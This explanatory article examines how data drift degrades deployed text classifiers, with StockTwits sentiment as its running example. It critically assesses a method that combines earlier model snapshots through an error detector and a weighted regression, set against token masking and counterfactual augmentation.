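# Keeping a deployed classifier accurate under drift without retraining: combining earlier model versions, compared with data augmentation and token masking

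## A deployed classifier, drift and what counts as retraining

A text classifier sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of categories. It learns its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction, from examples that people have labelled. After deployment, it classifies texts that nobody has labelled, and the people who write them change their subjects, vocabulary and opinions. Drift is a change over time in the data a classifier receives, and it often reduces accuracy. The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on newer data. Another is to keep its earlier versions and combine their predictions.

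Suppose a firm runs a classifier that marks investors' posts as bullish (the writer expects a price to rise) or bearish (the writer expects it to fall). At the end of each month, the firm updates the classifier on that month's labelled posts. Tesla's shares climb through the spring, most posts naming Tesla are bullish, and the classifier learns to associate the word "Tesla" with the bullish label. In June the shares fall. People now mention Tesla to complain about it or bet against it, and the classifier, still running on its May parameters, marks too many of their posts as bullish. *Predict the Future from the Past?* (Guo, Hu and Yang, 2023) uses Tesla to illustrate this failure. In its data from StockTwits, a social network for investors, the bullish share of posts naming Tesla tended to rise and fall with the stock's monthly return (a rank correlation of 0.459).

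Each monthly update leaves a saved set of parameters behind. A snapshot is one of these saved versions, trained on data up to a given month. The current model is the newest snapshot, the one that serves predictions by default; in June that is the May snapshot, with April's and March's still on disk. To see what drift costs, the firm tests the current model twice. The in-sample test uses labelled posts from May that the firm kept out of training, and the out-of-sample test uses posts from June. (Elsewhere "in-sample" often means the training examples themselves. Here it does not.)

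### Spurious and genuine cues

In this story, "Tesla" is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but does not determine it. "Bullish" is a genuine cue because it bears on the label. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) classes tokens (words or pieces of words) as genuine if they causally affect the label and spurious if they only correlate with it. In the paper's example, "Spielberg" appears so often in positive film reviews that a classifier marks a review as positive even when its writer was disappointed.

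Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, call a word causal in a document if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. In a reader's complaint about a free book that sounded boring, for example, "boring" helps determine the negative label and "free" does not, although "free" is common in negative reviews of Kindle books. This test depends on human judgement, so people will disagree about borderline words.

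Spurious cues are common, even in well-trained classifiers. Guo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple model with one coefficient per word, and listed the thirty words with the largest coefficients. The list included "bulls" and "bears", but also "caterpillar", "kellogg" and "devices", and most of the thirty had no direct connection with sentiment. Such words get large coefficients because they improve predictions for as long as their association with the labels lasts.

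### Three kinds of drift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each input X occurs with each label Y. It factors as either P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies drift by which of these factors changes.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same. A newly listed company fills the stream with posts about a product the classifier has never met, but any given post would still get the label it would have got before.
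- **Label shift** is a change in the label proportions, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. The market sours and bearish posts go from a fifth of the total to a third, though a typical bearish post reads as it always did.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the relation between input and label, P(Y|X). *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) gives "sick" and "fire" as words that can move from negative to positive over time, so that the same sentence comes to deserve the opposite label.

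Papers use these terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, which includes all three kinds above. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens* that real data seldom contain only one kind at a time. Guo and colleagues assume only that the joint distribution differs from one month to the next, so the losses they measure may reflect a mix of all three.

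A spurious cue fails when its relation to the label changes, which is a narrow case of a change in the relation between input and label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change in the probability of a label given the spurious attribute, while the probability of that label given the rest of the input stays the same. One of its examples is a classifier that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals. The first hospital had deliberately picked training notes with many such mentions, and the classifier came to associate that hospital's notes with them. When the hospital starts sending its ordinary notes, the classifier overestimates how often they mention substance abuse, even though neither substance abuse nor the way doctors describe it has changed.

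The Tesla case works the same way. A post predicting that Tesla will miss its delivery targets is bearish in both May and June. Someone labelling whole posts by hand would see a change in the mix of posts mentioning the company, but not in the labelling rule. With "sick", the rule itself has changed, so a method that only removes spurious cues doesn't fix the error.

The other two kinds of drift affect a spurious cue less, though label shift can make the cue seem to have broken. Suppose "Tesla" appears in 12% of bullish posts and 8% of bearish ones. If 70% of all posts are bullish, then 78% of the posts naming Tesla are bullish. If the overall share drops to 40%, the share among Tesla posts drops to 50%, and the name alone no longer favours either label. Yet the name is still one and a half times as common in bullish posts as in bearish ones, because only the overall share of bullish posts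 has changed. The cue points to the wrong label once the name is more common in bearish posts than in bullish ones. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) treats changes in the mix of subgroups as a case that neither covariate shift nor label shift describes. Its example is an image classifier that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them and fails on a cow standing on sand.

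### F1 and the F1 drop

Plain accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, hides a good deal when one label is much more common than the other. Most StockTwits posts are bullish, so a program that marked everything bullish would score well and be useless. F1 looks at one class at a time. For the bearish class, precision is the share of posts marked bearish that really are bearish, and recall is the share of truly bearish posts that the classifier marks as such. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

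F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The counts in the May column below come from a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), recast here as counts of posts. The June column is invented and shows the classifier making ten more mistakes on each class than in May.

| | May (in-sample) | June (out-of-sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Bearish posts marked bearish | 80 | 70 |
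| Bearish posts marked bullish | 20 | 30 |
| Bullish posts marked bearish | 90 | 100 |
| Bullish posts marked bullish | 810 | 800 |
| F1, bearish class | 59.3 | 51.9 |
| F1, bullish class | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| Average F1 | 76.5 | 72.2 |

In May the classifier marks 170 posts as bearish and is right about 80 of them, a precision of 47.1%. It catches 80 of the 100 bearish posts, a recall of 80%, for an F1 of 59.3 out of 100. The F1 drop is in-sample F1 minus out-of-sample F1, which is 76.5 − 72.2 = 4.3 points. Accuracy falls only from 89% to 87%. Almost all of the F1 drop comes from the bearish class, where ten extra misses out of 100 have a far larger effect than ten out of 900.

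The average in the last row is the plain mean of the two class scores, which is called the "macro" average in the Python library scikit-learn (*sklearn.metrics.f1_score*). Guo and colleagues use the same formula. The formula is worth checking in other papers, because *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) reports that a second one is used under the same name. The second formula averages precision and recall over the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. The two results can differ by up to 50 points.

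A classifier that is poor in both months has a small F1 drop, so the drop means little without the two scores behind it. F1 also changes when only the class mix changes, as Opitz shows and as Baygin and colleagues also show. Suppose the May classifier still catches 80% of bearish posts and wrongly flags 10% of bullish ones in June, but 200 of June's 1,000 posts are bearish instead of 100. Average F1 rises to 82.5 and the F1 drop is about −6, although the classifier has not improved. A single month's drop is therefore weak evidence. An average over many months is better, provided that the label proportions do not trend one way throughout.

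### Three ways to train over time

A firm that updates its classifier every month has to decide which data to use and which parameters to start from. Guo and colleagues compare three options.

"Old Data, New Model" trains a new model from scratch on every labelled example up to the present month. This gives it the most varied examples, but last month's posts may be a small share of them. "New Data, New Model" also starts from scratch but uses only the newest month. It has far fewer examples, though they are as close as possible to the posts it will classify next, unless the market changes direction.

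Sequential fine-tuning, their "New Data, Old Model", starts from the previous month's parameters and continues training on only the new month's data. Older months influence the model only through the inherited parameters. The known risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier.

Other variants are also used in practice. In *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*, Peleška and Šír (2026) work with databases rather than text. They compare sequential fine-tuning with a version that keeps the inherited parameters but trains on the whole history again, and another that oversamples the newest data. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes giving older examples less weight, as a middle way between pooling all the data and using only the latest.

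Any of these routines produces snapshots if someone saves them. Holzinger and Colletti, for example, train on all the data so far and store every version. When each model is trained only on its own month, the March snapshot reflects only March's data. But under sequential fine-tuning, the May model is the March model after further training, so the two may well share mistakes. The 2023 study tests its method for combining snapshots on sequentially fine-tuned ones.

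### What "without retraining" means

Guo and colleagues list as an advantage that their method does not require retraining the sentiment models. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the classifiers are still updated every month, and without those updates there would be no snapshots to combine. The method also needs its own labelled data to fit two small add-on models. One is an error detector, which predicts whether the current model will misclassify an input, and the other is a regression that sets the weight of each snapshot. The study calls the error detector an out-of-distribution detector, though its training labels record whether the classifier got an example wrong. The researchers set aside 15% of each month's labelled posts for the add-on models, fitted both on data from January 2014 to June 2015, and evaluated the method on the following eighteen months.

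The method avoids training the classifiers again on altered data. Both rival methods in the study change the training posts, by hiding words or adding new examples, and then run the monthly sequence of updates on the changed posts to get a different set of classifiers. "Retraining-free" therefore means that the parameters of the classifiers already trained stay as they are, though small add-on models may be fitted. One form of masking also meets this definition. Wang and colleagues include a variant that hides spurious words only at inference, when the classifier makes its predictions, to avoid training again. The 2023 comparison used masking in both training and inference.

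Two conditions of the study limit how far its result generalizes. The researchers measure out-of-sample F1 only on the month right after the current model's latest training data, so the current model is never more than a month old, though the older snapshots combined with it are. The experiments therefore cover only the gap between two scheduled updates. A classifier that is no longer updated is a different and probably harder case. Labels were also unusually easy to get, because StockTwits users tag their own posts as bullish or bearish. A hospital or a court would have to pay someone to label each month's documents before it could update a classifier or fit an error detector.

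The three methods under comparison are these:

- **Combining earlier versions.** When the error detector flags an input, the system replaces the current model's prediction with a weighted combination of predictions from the current model and the snapshots just before it.
- **Token masking.** The operator identifies words that look like spurious cues, such as company names, and hides them from the classifier in training, at inference, or both.
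- **Counterfactual augmentation.** The operator adds copies of training examples in which a genuine cue gives way to its opposite and the label flips, so that a negative review calling a free book "boring" gains a positive twin calling it "interesting", and "free" appears equally often under both labels.

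## Measuring how much accuracy drift costs

An operator choosing among these methods first needs to know how much accuracy drift is costing, since that loss sets a rough ceiling on what any of them can recover. A rolling test measures it by replaying past data in order:

1. Train a model on data up to month t, keeping part of month t out of training.
2. Score the model in-sample, on the held-out part of month t.
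3. Score the same model out-of-sample, on posts from month t+1.
4. Move forward one month, repeat, and average each score over all the months.

Guo and colleagues ran this test on 36 months of StockTwits posts, which gives 35 pairs of consecutive months. They randomly split each month's posts into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

Besides smoothing out noise, averaging cancels most of the effect of some months being harder to classify than others. A single pair compares two different months, so a hard June looks like drift even if drift hasn't hurt the May model. Over the whole run, months 2 to 35 each count twice, once as the newest month for one model and once as the following month for the model before it, so their difficulty cancels out. The first and last months count only once, so if one is 10 points harder than the other, the average F1 drop changes by 10/35,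 or about 0.3 points.

*Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2025) used a different correction because it had only four periods of dated customer reviews in each language. It subtracted the score of a model trained on the test period from the older model's score on that period, so both scores came from the same reviews. It also cut every period to the same size, to avoid mistaking the benefit of more data for that of newer data. English, French and Danish classifiers trained on the first period lost more than 3% on the last, which came three years later for English and French and about six years later for Danish.

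### The drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti test every stored model on every period and put the scores in a square table called the drift matrix. The entry M_ij is the score on period j of the model trained on all data through period i. The diagonal holds the in-sample scores, and the cells with j greater than i hold scores on periods after the model's training data. A rolling test fills in only the diagonal and the cells where j = i + 1, because it tests each model just one period ahead.

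Three numbers summarize the matrix: the average of the diagonal, the average of all the future cells, and the difference between the two, called decay. Averaging the cells at each fixed gap between training and testing, then plotting those averages against the gap, gives a "forgetting curve". The curve shows how much accuracy a model typically loses after one year, two years and so on.

One dataset contains 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, which the models classify by sex. A small plain neural network decayed the least, losing 7.1 points of accuracy, while a large convolutional network, a type designed for images, lost 13.7. But the convolutional network still classified 79.0% of future portraits correctly, compared with 62.3% for the plain network, so choosing the model with the least decay would have meant choosing a much less accurate one.

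The text results were similar in one task and nearly flat in the other. For predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, the steadiest model was built on DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model whose parameters stayed fixed. Its error grew by 0.043. A small transformer's error grew by 0.090 but was still lower on future reviews (0.776 against 0.849). For sorting scientific papers into seven subjects, 18 of the 20 models lost between 2.5 and 3.7 points of AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 50%). Holzinger and Colletti's text models all used features from RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, which had already learned the vocabulary of the papers, so a classifier trained from scratch may lose more.

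Decay also depends on both the age of the model and the difficulty of the test. The large convolutional network trained through 1978 scored 85.9% on that year's portraits and 91.4% on later ones, a negative decay. The model can't have improved with age, so the later portraits were presumably easier. Differences in difficulty don't cancel out here as they do in the rolling test, because late periods fill far more of the future cells than early ones. Comparing each future cell with the diagonal cell for the same test period, as Liu and colleagues do, would help separate age from difficulty.

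### What the StockTwits test found

The StockTwits dataset has 418,893 posts from January 2014 to December 2016, or about 11,600 a month, of which roughly 1,750 are in that month's test set. Guo and colleagues tested a logistic regression on word counts, an LSTM (a network that reads a post word by word), and three pretrained language models that they fine-tuned on the posts: BERT, RoBERTa and FinBERT, which is specialized for financial text. They also prompted GPT-3.5 without training it.

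The table gives average F1 over the 35 pairs of months for each way of training. The first two models build their vocabulary from their training data, so the researchers did not fine-tune them sequentially.

| Model | Training | In-sample F1 | Out-of-sample F1 | F1 drop | F1 drop, bearish class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All data | 62.3 | 61.2 | 1.18 | 2.10 |
| | Newest month | 68.7 | 63.1 | 5.55 | 10.04 |
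| LSTM | All data | 73.6 | 71.0 | 2.62 | 4.51 |
| | Newest month | 67.5 | 62.2 | 5.37 | 9.42 |
| BERT | All data | 67.4 | 66.2 | 1.19 | 1.95 |
| | Newest month | 72.5 | 67.8 | 4.70 | 8.27 |
| | Sequential | 79.1 | 75.8 | 3.31 | 5.67 |
| RoBERTa | All data | 69.9 | 68.9 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| | Newest month | 74.3 | 70.3 | 3.96 | 6.80 |
| | Sequential | 80.4 | 77.9 | 2.45 | 4.18 |
| FinBERT | All data | 64.9 | 63.9 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
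| | Newest month | 71.0 | 65.6 | 5.38 | 9.52 |
| | Sequential | 76.7 | 73.3 | 3.44 | 6.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 66.4 | 67.5 | −1.10 | −1.50 |

All thirteen trained classifiers did worse on the following month's data. The later comparison of the three methods starts from the sequentially fine-tuned classifiers, so there is a loss of only a few points for the methods to recover.

On next month's posts, which the firm has to classify, BERT reaches an F1 of 75.8 with sequential fine-tuning and 66.2 when trained on all data, a gap of 9.6 points. The gap is 9.0 points for RoBERTa and 9.4 for FinBERT. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on all data is the most robust strategy because it has the smallest F1 drop, which for BERT is 1.2 points, against 3.3 for sequential fine-tuning. They describe a trade-off between in-sample and out-of-sample performance, but sequential fine-tuning scores higher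 on both.

The researchers do not explain why training on all the data does so badly. The result is odd because the pooled data include the newest month, yet BERT's out-of-sample score falls from 67.8 when trained on that month alone to 66.2 when trained on the pooled data. The same change raises the LSTM's score from 62.2 to 71.0. Too little training on the pooled data could explain BERT's drop, though nothing in the paper confirms this. Class imbalance is not the main reason, because the gap is still 8.5 points after the researchers repeat bearish posts until the classes are equal in size.

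The age of the examples probably accounts for only part of the gap. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities. Drawing a fixed number of examples from the latest year instead of all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year by 2.6 points, a useful gain but much smaller than the 9.6-point gap.

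**F1 falls most on the minority class, bearish posts.** With sequentially fine-tuned BERT, F1 on bullish posts falls by about one point, from 93.1 to 92.1, while F1 on bearish posts falls from 65.1 to 59.5. The bearish class accounts for about 85% of the drop in average F1. Some of this is because the same number of errors lowers F1 more in a small class, but repeating the bearish posts in the dataset cuts BERT's bearish drop only from 5.7 to 4.8 points. The average understates the loss for a firm that most wants to catch bearish posts.

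### Does a bigger shift mean a bigger loss?

To check whether the drop follows the amount of drift, Guo and colleagues measured how far each token's association with the labels moved between consecutive months:

D = Σ_v p_t(v) × KL( p_t(y|v) ‖ p_{t+1}(y|v) )

Here p_t(v) is the frequency of token v in month t, and p_t(y|v) gives the proportions of bullish and bearish labels when v is present. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of proportions match and grows quickly as they differ more. If the bullish share for "Tesla" falls from 80% to 75%, the divergence is 0.007. If it falls to 50%, the divergence is 0.19, more than 25 times as large. Weighting by frequency keeps rare tokens from dominating the sum.

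The rank correlation between D and the F1 drop was 0.385 for BERT (p = 0.020), 0.345 for RoBERTa (p = 0.039) and 0.281 for FinBERT (p = 0.096). The researchers call the relationship significant, but FinBERT's result is not significant at the usual 5% level. Even BERT's correlation is modest, since the two rankings share about 15% of their variation.

The kind of drift behind the correlation is also hard to identify. When the whole market turns bearish, the bullish share falls for almost every token and D rises. Since F1 also changes with the class mix, label shift alone could produce some of the correlation, even if every spurious cue still predicted the label. Computing D requires labels from the new month, so it can help explain a loss afterwards but can't be used to predict one.

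### GPT-3.5 and newer models

GPT-3.5 had a slightly negative F1 drop, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that larger models and more training text may reduce the damage from drift. But the model, a late-2022 version called text-davinci-003, had the same parameters in every month, and its only connection to month t was two example posts in the prompt. The two averages therefore come from one fixed model on nearly the same months, and they should be close however badly the model handles drift. Guo and colleagues also note that GPT-3.5's training text covers 2014 to 2017, so the StockTwits posts may not have been new to it.

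GPT-3.5 scored 67.5 out-of-sample, 8.3 points below sequentially fine-tuned BERT but slightly above BERT trained on all data. A 2026 model could do much better.

The more informative test for a model whose parameters never change is to sort texts by date and score each period separately. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hatevolution* with 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 76 to 60, while its F1 on other posts stayed near 74. Its training data run to October 2023, after the last of these posts, so the drop was not simply due to outdated training data.

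Much of that fall, however, comes from a change in the class mix. One tested model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly flagged a hateful post. If it marked every post as harmless, its F1 scores on harmless posts imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. Combining those shares with GPT-4o's scores gives a recall of about 80% on hateful posts in both years. GPT-4o did wrongly flag more of the harmless posts, about 36% in 2022 compared with 30% in 2017. But the change in mix alone would have lowered its F1 on hateful posts from 76 to about 63.

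Performance can also rise with time. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from July 2026, on material from different dates. Both versions got worse at matching citations to the cited works in more recent scientific papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news. Classifiers can also do worse on older text. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) found that existing classifiers reached 79% F1 on Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 and performed worst on the earlier years.

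*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy declined roughly linearly across models as the medical guidelines they were asked about became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. The measured decline also depends on the form of the questions. In *Test of Time* (2025), accuracy visibly fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from scientific papers, but not on questions that a language model had written from the same kind of source.

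GPT-3.5's possible head start would be hard to remove even by testing it on posts from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that such a comparison alone cannot separate memorized answers from a model's better knowledge of recent times. The usual check for memorization flagged four leading models on questions whose answers all postdated their training, so the models could not have memorized them.

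The largest loss in this recent work appears in *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), which describes a model trained once to predict engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Without updates, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so some of the patterns the model had learned had probably reversed. Retraining every quarter kept performance much steadier. This is one classifier on one task, but it shows that operators can learn little from a one-month F1 drop about how a classifier will perform over a year without updates.

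Test results also become less informative as they age. Thomas and colleagues used the past scores of 19 open models on 12 dated datasets to predict each model's next score. With yearly data, the average error was 3.1 points when they used the mean of all past scores and 2.0 when they used only the latest score. With monthly data, the errors were 2.2 and 1.7, and a forecasting model, Chronos-2, reduced the error to 1.3. A firm running a rolling test should therefore look at its latest out-of-sample scores as well as the long-run average. But it should be careful about choosing between models on one month's result, because in the monthly data the latest score identified the best model less often than the historical average did.

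### Signals that need no labels

All these measurements require labelled data from the new period. If labels arrive late or never, an operator can only watch the inputs and the classifier's outputs for signs of drift.

Bansal and Gangwani (2025), in *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, tested three sentiment classifiers on 12,279 posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 US election. They tracked average confidence, the entropy (spread) of the predictions, and how often consecutive posts received different labels, which rose from 47.3% to 56.5% during major events. Accuracy fell by as much as 23.4% on the COVID-19 tweets, while confidence fell by at most about 13%.

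The evidence that these signals work is weak. The researchers report that their method detected every event, compared with 75% for the best alternatives. But the sensitivity they list for the method is the 23.4% fall in accuracy, which nobody can calculate without labels. The effect size was also small (Cohen's d = 0.175).

A classifier can remain almost as confident as before while its error rate rises sharply. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), a model trained on Telegram posts from January had an error rate of 13% that month and 35% by May. Its average uncertainty, measured as one minus the probability it gave its chosen label, rose only from 0.21 to 0.24. From March to May, uncertainty did not rise, while the error rate climbed another seven percentage points. Uncertainty tracked the error rate more closely on Reddit posts, with a rank correlation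 of 0.90 against 0.60 on Telegram, but it still changed by less than 0.03 as the error rate more than doubled.

Some drift doesn't change these signals at all. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, changed how labels related to inputs in a dataset of 1.37 million loans without changing the inputs. The four monitors, which tracked inputs, scores, entropy and confidence, all measured exactly zero change, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Similarly, if "sick" becomes a compliment but people use it just as often in the same sentences, a classifier will give those sentences the same labels with the same confidence, even though some of the labels are now wrong.

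Disagreement between models is another signal. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) base their monitor on this signal in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, and report few false alarms when the data change without harming accuracy. A firm that keeps its snapshots already has several models to compare. But as Solozobov points out, disagreement gives no warning when all the models fail in the same way, which is a risk with sequentially fine-tuned snapshots.

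## Combining earlier versions' predictions on inputs the current model may get wrong

When drift makes the current model less accurate, last month's snapshot or the one before it may be right where the current model is wrong. On most posts, though, the current model is the best one available, so using older models on every post could introduce more errors than it corrects. Guo and colleagues therefore run the error detector first, then apply a regression on three snapshots only to the posts it flags.

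For each new post, the system works as follows:

1. The current model classifies the post.
2. The error detector reads the current model's internal representation of the post and predicts whether the label is wrong.
3. If the detector predicts no error, the system keeps the label.
4. If the detector predicts an error, the system also runs the two snapshots before the current model, takes a weighted sum of all three predictions, and uses the label that results.

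In June, the three snapshots are those of May, April and March.

### How the error detector learns

The detector needs examples of errors caused by drift, and nobody can label the cause of an error directly. Guo and colleagues get around this by comparing two models on the same post. Take a labelled post from May that played no part in training the classifiers. If the May model misclassifies it, the researchers discard it. If the May model is right, they try an older model on it, say April's. The post gets the label 0 if the April model is also right and 1 if the April model is wrong. For a month i earlier than month j, and a post x_j that M_j (the model of month j) classifies correctly, the rule is:

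label(M_i, x_j) = 0 if M_i(x_j) = y_j, and 1 if M_i(x_j) ≠ y_j

The paper gives no reason for discarding posts, but a plausible one is that some posts are poor examples of drift. They are hard to classify in any month because the writer is being sarcastic or clicked the wrong tag, so even a model trained on that month's data gets them wrong. The remaining errors are ones that newer training data would have avoided.

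The researchers pair each model only with posts from the three months starting with the model's own month. This gives the detector more errors to learn from than a single month would, but some of these errors come from a model older than the current model ever is in deployment.

The detector itself is small. BERT adds a marker to the start of every text and computes a vector for that marker, usually called the CLS vector (for "classification"), which serves as a summary of the text. The classifier's final layer turns this vector into a bullish or bearish label. The detector is a two-layer network that reads the same vector, h:

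f(M, x) = W₂ · GELU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Training adjusts only these weights and constants, not the classifier's parameters.

Since the detector takes only this vector as input, it can learn that posts in some regions of the vector space tend to be misclassified, but not why. Some of those regions probably lie along the boundary between bullish and bearish, where the classifier is unsure anyway. A simpler detector would flag every post whose predicted probability is close to 50%. Guo and colleagues do not report how well that rule performs, so it is unclear how much the network adds.

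*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) suggests that an error detector that already uses a language model's outputs may gain little from also using the model's internal vectors. In its comparison of detectors for Qwen and Llama, adding these vectors raised AUC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) is a closer parallel. It looks for questions that the old version of a language model got right and the new version gets wrong. On multiple-choice questions, which have one discrete answer, as in sentiment classification, the new model's confidence best predicted these errors among the signals that need only one model.

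### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

The study calls its error detector an out-of-distribution detector, a term that normally means a detector of inputs unlike the training data. Errors are the better target because a model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector for two image classifiers on 27 datasets. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes the classifier had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images were altered versions of familiar ones.

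A classifier's internal features are also a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs. If it is given an airplane, it may confidently label it a cat or a dog, because it learned only the features that separate the two animals. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) still describes out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

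A June StockTwits post complaining about Tesla may look just like dozens of posts from May, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag it, even if the current model gets it wrong.

### One detector for all the snapshots

Guo and colleagues fit a single detector and use it with every snapshot. Guérin and colleagues note that two networks will usually make different errors, so their ideal monitors differ. A shared detector can partly adapt because its input is a vector from the model in use. But further training can change how a model encodes the same post, and the detector may then give wrong results on the new vectors.

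In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe (a small model that reads another model's internal vectors) scored 0.864 on the language model it was fitted to. After reinforcement learning had changed the language model, the same probe scored 0.714. Refitting the probe to the changed model raised the score to 0.792, recovering about half of the drop.

The other, more encouraging result comes from *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), which used probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. A probe fitted to an early checkpoint of one model still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, and probes on a second model, Apertus-8B, scored 0.716 to 0.768 on later checkpoints.

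Sequential fine-tuning should make sharing easier, because each snapshot starts from the one before it. The detector is also trained on many snapshots instead of one. But the last classifier it is used with has had eighteen more monthly updates than the last one it was fitted to. Guo and colleagues report only overall scores for the detector, which would not show a slow decline over those months.

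### The regression on three snapshots

For a flagged post from month t+1, the combined score is:

ŷ = α₀M_t(x) + α₁M_{t−1}(x) + α₂M_{t−2}(x) + ε

M_t is the current model, and M_{t−1} and M_{t−2} are the two snapshots before it. The weights α₀, α₁ and α₂ set how much each model's prediction counts. Guo and colleagues describe ε as an error term estimated from past data, which in practice would be a constant added to every score. They chose three snapshots by trial.

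The weights come from regressing each post's true label (1 for bullish, 0 for bearish) on the predictions of the models from the three months before the post. The regression uses labelled posts from April 2014 to June 2015. The models are one to three months old when they make these predictions, as they are in deployment.

Suppose Caterpillar, the machinery company, has a bad May, and the May model comes to associate its name with bearish posts. In June somebody writes that Caterpillar's orders are picking up and that they are buying more. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and no constant, the calculation might look like this:

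| Snapshot | Weight | Bullish score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May (current) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| April | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| March | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Combined | | | 0.57 |

The May model alone would label the post bearish, because 0.40 is below 0.5. The combined score of 0.57 changes the label to bullish, which is correct.

The change depends on the May model being unsure. With these weights and older scores, the label changes only if the May score is above 0.26. A score of 0.20 would have given a total of 0.47, and the label would have stayed bearish. The combination therefore usually keeps the current model's label when that model is confident, whether the label is right or wrong.

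This example assumes the regression uses probabilities, but the paper does not specify whether it uses those or plain labels. With labels of 0 and 1, the two older snapshots would contribute 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, an exact tie. If the current model's weight were above 0.5, the older snapshots' labels could never change the result.

Combining models doesn't correct the Tesla error, because the March, April and May models all associate the name with bullish posts. For a June complaint about the company, they might give scores of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80, which combine to 0.76, so the complaint is still wrongly labeled bullish. Older models help when the newest month was unusual and the market has since returned to something like its earlier state, but they help little when the market does something that appears in none of the models' training data.

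The two stages are mismatched, because the detector learns to find errors that a *later* model avoids, while the regression tries to correct them with *earlier* models. The June model may well classify the Tesla complaint correctly because it was trained on similar posts. If so, the post is a good training example for the detector, but the operator still doesn't know whether the March model can classify it correctly.

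A second mismatch may come from the data used to fit the weights. Guo and colleagues do not mention restricting the regression to flagged posts. If they fitted it on all posts, the weights suit an average post, on which the current model is usually right. The current model is more likely to be wrong on flagged posts, so the best weights for those might give it less influence.

### Whether the weights are fixed

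Guo and colleagues write that their method differs from an ensemble that gives each model a fixed weight, because a model's weight depends on how recent it is. The weight of any particular snapshot does change as it ages. In the example, the May model has a weight of 0.5 for June posts, 0.3 for July posts and 0.2 for August posts, and is not used after that.

The method is a fixed-weight ensemble of the three most recent models, applied to flagged posts. The newest model always gets a weight of 0.5, the next 0.3 and the oldest 0.2, whatever the post contains and however well each model has done lately. Guo and colleagues fitted the weights once and kept them for the whole evaluation.

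The paper also states that more recent models get higher weights. Ordinary linear regression does not guarantee this, and readers cannot check it because the paper does not report the fitted weights. Because the snapshots make similar predictions, the regression could give one of them a negative weight.

The term "autoregressive", which the paper borrows from time-series analysis, can also be misleading. An autoregressive model of temperature predicts tomorrow's value from the values of previous days. Here, all three predictions are about the same post, and the outcomes of earlier posts have no influence once the weights have been fitted. Only the models making the predictions vary over time.

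### What the detector's scores imply

On its test set, the detector for BERT flags 86% of the classifier's errors (its recall) and passes 80% of the posts the classifier got right. Only 23% of the posts it flags are errors (its precision).

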